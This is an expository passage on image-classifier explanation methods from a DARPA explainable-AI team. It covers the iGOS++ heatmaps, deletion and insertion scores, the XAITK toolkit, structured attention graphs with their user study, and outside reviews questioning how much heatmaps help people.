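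None of these replies removes the effect of the blurred image. Qi and colleagues used a stronger blur than Petsiuk's team because the original sometimes left the classifier with some confidence. This change altered the scores of Petsiuk's own method, so rankings based on small differences deserve some caution. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) conclude in their survey of the field, *xAI-CV*, that no heatmap measure, including deletion and insertion, is an absolute standard.

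Both methods also work poorly when the classifier is wrong or very unsure, which Qi and colleagues define as a confidence below 0.01. This limit is more serious for DARPA's purposes, because DARPA wanted users to know when a system fails, and users most need an explanation when the answer is wrong. In Qi and colleagues' example of a failure, the insertion curve stays flat until nearly all the pixels have been restored, as it does with the adversarial images. Nguyen and colleagues find that most studies in the field explain correct predictions and neglect failures. The X-ray case was easier because the letter appeared on images of patients who did have COVID-19, so the classifier was right for a bad reason. Accuracy figures don't reveal that kind of flaw, but iGOS++ is well suited to finding it. When the classifier is wrong, users can at least treat a flat insertion curve as a warning not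 to rely on the heatmap.

### Later research

Researchers have continued to use deletion and insertion since the DARPA program ended. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two curves as a standard evaluation tool. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) applies them to models that answer questions about pictures in free text. *Learn to Rank* (2026) goes further than iGOS++ by training a network to produce heatmaps with the two scores as the target. Researchers who do this in effect accept the scores as a definition of a good heatmap, so it is harder to use the scores to settle the objection about grading.

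Newer methods have overtaken iGOS++. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a mask method that beats it on deletion, insertion and ROAD, a related set of tests that also remove pixels. But iGOS++ still performed fairly well after five years. On insertion, SEAMS's lead over iGOS++ was less than a third of its lead over integrated gradients, and smaller than its leads over LeGrad and DAVE.

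### DARPA's toolkit and Pentagon testing

iGOS++ also became part of DARPA's Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK, but only in a limited sense. Kitware, a software company that had taken part in the DARPA program, built the first version during a one-year follow-on project, according to Kitware (2023). The name covers both a catalogue of contributions from the program's teams and a maintained software package for making heatmaps, called xaitk-saliency.

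XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* lists iGOS++ near the after-action review from the Oregon State game studies. The method's entry, XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, recommends it to developers looking for errors in their data and to experts looking for interesting features. The entry also repeats the warning about wrong and low-confidence predictions, and links to the group's repository for the code.

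The maintained package does not include iGOS++. XAITK's *Implementations* lists methods that cover parts of an image and measure how the output changes, including RISE, the random-mask method from the same 2018 paper as the deletion and insertion scores. In *Xaitk-Saliency*, Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023) write that the package supports only methods that use just a model's inputs and outputs, and they leave gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM to future work. According to the package's documentation, this is because people who test AI systems may not have access to the model's internals. iGOS++ needs gradients, which come from inside the network. Li's group calls the classifiers it explains "black boxes", but they are not black boxes in the stricter sense of exposing only inputs and outputs.

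In the group's tests on ResNet50 at 224 by 224 pixels, RISE scored 0.120 on deletion and 0.564 on insertion, well behind iGOS++, and took about a minute per image. However, a tester with a contractor's sealed model can run RISE but not iGOS++.

XAITK then moved into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon program that develops software for testing AI. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* traces the toolkit to the DARPA program, and Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit. JATIC belonged to the Chief Digital and AI Office, whose page *Analytic Tools* lists explainability among the qualities JATIC's software tests. The Pentagon renamed this office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's head promised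 existing programs would continue uninterrupted.

OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* shows how a tester might use the package alongside other JATIC tools. Its example uses D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detection, on photographs containing people and objects. A reasonable heatmap can require 1,000 or more masked copies of a single image. The tutorial advises testers to choose a few important images, such as those on which two models disagree, because a person generally has to interpret each heatmap.

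## Showing several explanations of one image

While developing I-GOS, Li's group found photographs whose deletion and insertion curves conflicted. In a picture of a school bus, a small region was enough for the classifier to recognize the bus with high confidence, but the confidence also stayed high when the group removed that region and kept everything else. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the group takes this as a hint that a classifier can reach the same answer from several cues, in which case a single heatmap leaves out the alternatives.

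### Why one set of weights isn't enough

Suppose a photograph of a bird has four patches, and the classifier recognizes the bird from A and B together or from C and D together. The confidences below are invented:

| Visible patches | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.9 |
| Any three | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| C and D | 0.9 |
| Any other pair | 0.2 |
| Any one patch | 0.1 |

Removing any single patch changes nothing, because the other three always include a complete pair. Someone who measured importance by removing one patch at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

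A user who adds up the weights of the visible patches can't always tell which of two pictures would get the higher confidence, however the weights are chosen. A picture showing A and B gets higher confidence than one showing A and C, so B must weigh more than C. But a picture showing C and D gets higher confidence than one showing B and D, so C must weigh more than B. The user needs the rule "A and B, or C and D", and a heatmap can't show which patches belong together.

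Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often real photographs have several explanations and designed a diagram to show them. Their paper, *One Explanation is Not Enough*, appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Searching for sufficient regions

A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of patches that, shown alone, gives at least 90% of the classifier's confidence in the full image, and that contains no smaller set that does the same. In the example, A with B qualifies, and so does C with D. A, B and C together also reach the threshold, but that set isn't minimal because C is unnecessary. The threshold depends on the classifier's confidence in the full image, so if that confidence is 0.6, an explanation needs 0.54.

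The group divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid, which gives 49 patches. Even at this coarse resolution there are about 8.2 billion ways to choose ten patches, far too many to try. They therefore used beam search, which keeps only a few promising sets at each step. With a beam width of three, it works as follows:

1. The program computes an ordinary heatmap and takes the three highest-ranked patches as three starting sets.
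2. It makes 15 larger versions of each set by adding one more highly ranked patch.
3. It runs the classifier on all 45 versions, with the rest of the image blacked out, and keeps the three with the highest confidence.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the sets pass the 90% threshold.

Beam search can miss explanations because it discards most candidates and relies on a heatmap to suggest patches. A wider beam finds more explanations but takes longer, about 28 seconds per image at a width of 15 compared with 11 seconds at a width of 3.

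About 80% of the ImageNet photographs had an explanation of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. With the same number of patches, Grad-CAM and I-GOS could explain only about 50%. This test favors beam search, which looks directly for sufficient regions, whereas I-GOS looks for regions whose removal lowers the confidence. iGOS++ rewards both and would have been a fairer comparison, but it was not included. The sample size is unclear because Shitole and colleagues report 50,000 images, while the group's later summary gives 5,000. Either is large enough for these percentages.

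The group concluded that the locality assumption holds for most images. The other 20% needed between 11 and all 49 patches. The 80% figure may be slightly low because blacking out patches creates artificial edges that can confuse a classifier. When the group blurred the hidden patches instead, the same number of patches explained more images.

### How many explanations an image has

The group counted two explanations as different only if they shared at most one patch. With a beam width of 15, it found exactly one explanation for 59% of images, two for 16%, three for 8%, four for 5% and five for 2%. This fits the later summary's figure of about 30% of images with more than one explanation. That figure falls to about 18% if explanations may not share any patches.

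A second table in the same paper contradicts these percentages. It gives the most common number of explanations as three for the same search and two for a beam width of three, but neither is possible if most images have exactly one. It also reports a mean of 4.5 explanations per image. To reach that mean, the 10% of images missing from the percentages would need about 31 explanations each, and the reported variance of 7.2 is far too small for such a spread. Shitole and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

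The 30% figure is safer to use because it is the more modest claim and the group repeated it later. It somewhat weakens the paper's argument, though. In the published abstract of *One Explanation is Not Enough*, the group writes that there are "often many other maps" that explain a classification equally well, but the percentages suggest this is true of a sizable minority of images.

These results are for VGGNet, a fairly old CNN. On ResNet-50 the search found slightly fewer explanations per image. *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation* (Jiang, 2024) applied the same kind of search to more types of network. Traditional CNNs tended to be "disjunctive": any of several small regions could be enough for the classification. Transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer CNN design, were more "compositional": they based a decision jointly on many patches, so removing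 some of them lowered the confidence but often left the answer unchanged. A diagram of alternatives is therefore likely to be most useful for the older networks that Li's group studied.

### Building a structured attention graph

A search can return many explanations that differ by only a patch or two, and showing all of them would overwhelm a user. The group's diagram, the structured attention graph (SAG), starts with three explanations as its roots. The program chooses them one at a time, adding the explanation that overlaps least with those already chosen.

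Below each root, the program draws every version of it with one patch removed, along with the classifier's confidence in that version. It then repeats this for each new version, stopping wherever the confidence is below 40%, which keeps the diagram small enough to read. A large drop in confidence from one picture to the next suggests that the removed patch was important in that combination.

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a seashore that VGGNet classified as a shopping cart. The graph shows that the classifier had mistaken a fence for a cart and counted the fence's reflection as further evidence. Its confidence in "shopping cart" was more than 83% with both visible and 52% with only the fence. The reflection was not enough on its own. A heatmap might have highlighted both but would not have shown how they combined.

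This example is encouraging because iGOS++ works poorly on many wrong predictions. The paper includes a few other mistakes, such as a library that the classifier labeled a prison and a race car it labeled a space shuttle. But these are selected examples, and the group did not measure how often the graphs help people understand a mistake.

### The user study

Shitole and colleagues randomly assigned 60 engineering students to see one of three kinds of explanation: structured attention graphs, I-GOS heatmaps or Grad-CAM heatmaps. Each student answered questions about ten ImageNet photographs. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden, and the student had to choose the copy that the classifier would be more confident about. Students answered each question first without an explanation and then with one. They also rated how sure they were, from 0 to 100.

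Unlike the gull study, this one tested participants' understanding of the classifier, because they already knew what was in the photograph and had to predict how the classifier would respond.

The students with graphs got an average of 8.6 out of ten questions right. Those with I-GOS averaged 5.4 and those with Grad-CAM averaged 5.3, barely above the five expected from guessing. The graphs' advantage over each type of heatmap was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). According to the group's later summary, the graphs raised accuracy from 57% without an explanation to 86%, while both heatmaps lowered it slightly. The group suspects that the heatmaps led students to focus on one explanation and overlook the others.

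Students spent about 70% more time on a question with a graph than on one with a heatmap. With an earlier version of the graphs, participants had taken 140% more time than with no explanation and performed no better. The group noticed that participants spent much of this time trying to match the patches in the question to the pictures in the graph, so it added a feature that highlighted the relevant parts of the graph when a participant clicked on one of the two options. Response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose from 66% to 86%.

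To find out which parts of the design mattered, the group recruited 40 more participants. Half used graphs without the clicking feature, and the other half could click but saw only the three roots. Both sets of participants scored significantly lower than the students with the full version. The graphs without clicking still did significantly better than either heatmap, which seems inconsistent with the failure of the earlier version. The choice of baseline may explain this. An accuracy of 66% is well above the heatmaps' 53% or 54%, but closer to the 57% that students scored with no explanation.

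The students' confidence ratings matter for appropriate trust because people who know their understanding is weak can check further before relying on a system. Students with heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so their confidence did not indicate whether they understood the classifier. Students with graphs were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. However, the students rated their own predictions and never had to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer, so the study tested one part of appropriate trust but not trust in the classifier itself.

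### How far the result goes

The questions suited the graphs because students had to compare the classifier's confidence in two partly hidden images, and a graph consists of such images labeled with that confidence. The exact combinations in the questions did not appear in the graph, so students could not copy an answer. But they could look for a similar picture, and clicking on an option helped them find it. A student could do well this way without forming much of a mental model.

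In the group's defense, this information is about the classifier, and a heatmap doesn't contain it. The four-patch example shows why the heatmap groups might do no better than chance on some questions, however carefully they looked. But that also makes a heatmap a weak baseline for this task. A plain list of similar masked images with their confidences would have been a harder test of whether the graph structure helps. The version with only the three roots comes closest to such a list. Students scored lower with it, but it also gave them less information.

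The choice of photographs favored the graphs too. According to the group's later summary, the study focused on images with several explanations, which make up only about 30% of ImageNet. For an image with one explanation, a heatmap might be just as good and quicker to read. The students could also see the graph while answering questions about the same photograph. A stricter test of their mental models would remove the graph and use new photographs.

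The participants were engineering students aged 18 to 30, who are probably more comfortable with diagrams and probabilities than many users. DARPA's intelligence analysts might also be less willing to spend 70% more time on each image.

### Outside evidence on heatmaps

Other researchers have found that heatmaps often fail to help people. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm, with some studies reporting more than one of these outcomes. These percentages don't measure how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

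How much heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. They helped more often when people were judging the AI than when they were judging the image. The evidence was most consistent for finding biases, and Li's group used iGOS++ for this purpose on the COVID-19 X-rays. Heatmaps could mislead people even in this task. In one study that Müller describes, people could not always tell from them whether a network had relied on an image's content or its caption.

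Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants had to predict an AI's answers, and the usefulness of heatmaps depended on the task. Heatmaps helped people detect a bias and learn how the AI distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but didn't help them understand why it kept confusing two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the fox heatmaps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong. A heatmap shows where a network found its evidence, which helps little if the evidence for both answers is in the same place.

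Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images, even when the task was hard or the participants were experts. In one medical study, heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. The main exception was training, where people who saw heatmaps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.

Müller also raises a doubt about the group's decision to concentrate on better heatmaps. Automatic measures of a heatmap's quality usually don't match how much it helps people, so good deletion and insertion scores can't replace a user study. In a study where people guessed the ages of faces, distorted heatmaps worked as well as normal ones. But the choice of method sometimes matters. In another study, Grad-CAM helped people notice that an AI relied on an artifact in the data, while people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance.

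The review is more favorable to showing several heatmaps at once. It includes the structured attention graphs and a bird-sorting study by Qi and colleagues, and in both cases people did better than with a standard heatmap. Across the 25 studies that compared standard heatmaps with an extended version or another type of explanation, the standard heatmaps did worse in 76%. These results call for some caution because about half of the publications in the review used their user study to support a new technical method, and researchers who have just invented a method are likely to choose a task that suits it, as Li's group did.

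### What DARPA learned about users

By the end of the program, DARPA's teams had run user studies with about 12,700 participants. Turek, the official who took over the program in 2019, summarizes the results in a set of slides titled *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also hurt performance.

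Li's group ran into several of these problems. The breast-cancer cells were too easy for the explanations to help, and the first version of the graphs took too much effort to read. The finding about wrong answers, which Müller also reports for studies where people judged an AI, raises a concern about I-GOS and iGOS++, which have trouble with wrong predictions. The shopping-cart example suggests that the graphs might do better, but the user study of the graphs did not test this separately.

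In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the agency's retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) conclude that no single kind of explanation works for everyone. A doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and AI systems can't yet adapt to their audience like this. They also revise the assumption that accuracy and explainability trade off, since some systems performed better after their designers trained them to produce explanations. That finding doesn't apply to Li's methods, which leave the classifier unchanged.

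Gunning and colleagues still consider user studies the best way to judge an explanation, and they found that the most effective teams combined computer science with psychology or the study of human-computer interaction. Li's group came to a similar view after the trouble with the first graphs. But DARPA had dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, and in the final year the Naval Research Laboratory instead scored how well each team had designed its user studies. Those scores could show whether a study was sound, but not whether Li's graphs helped people more than another team's explanations.
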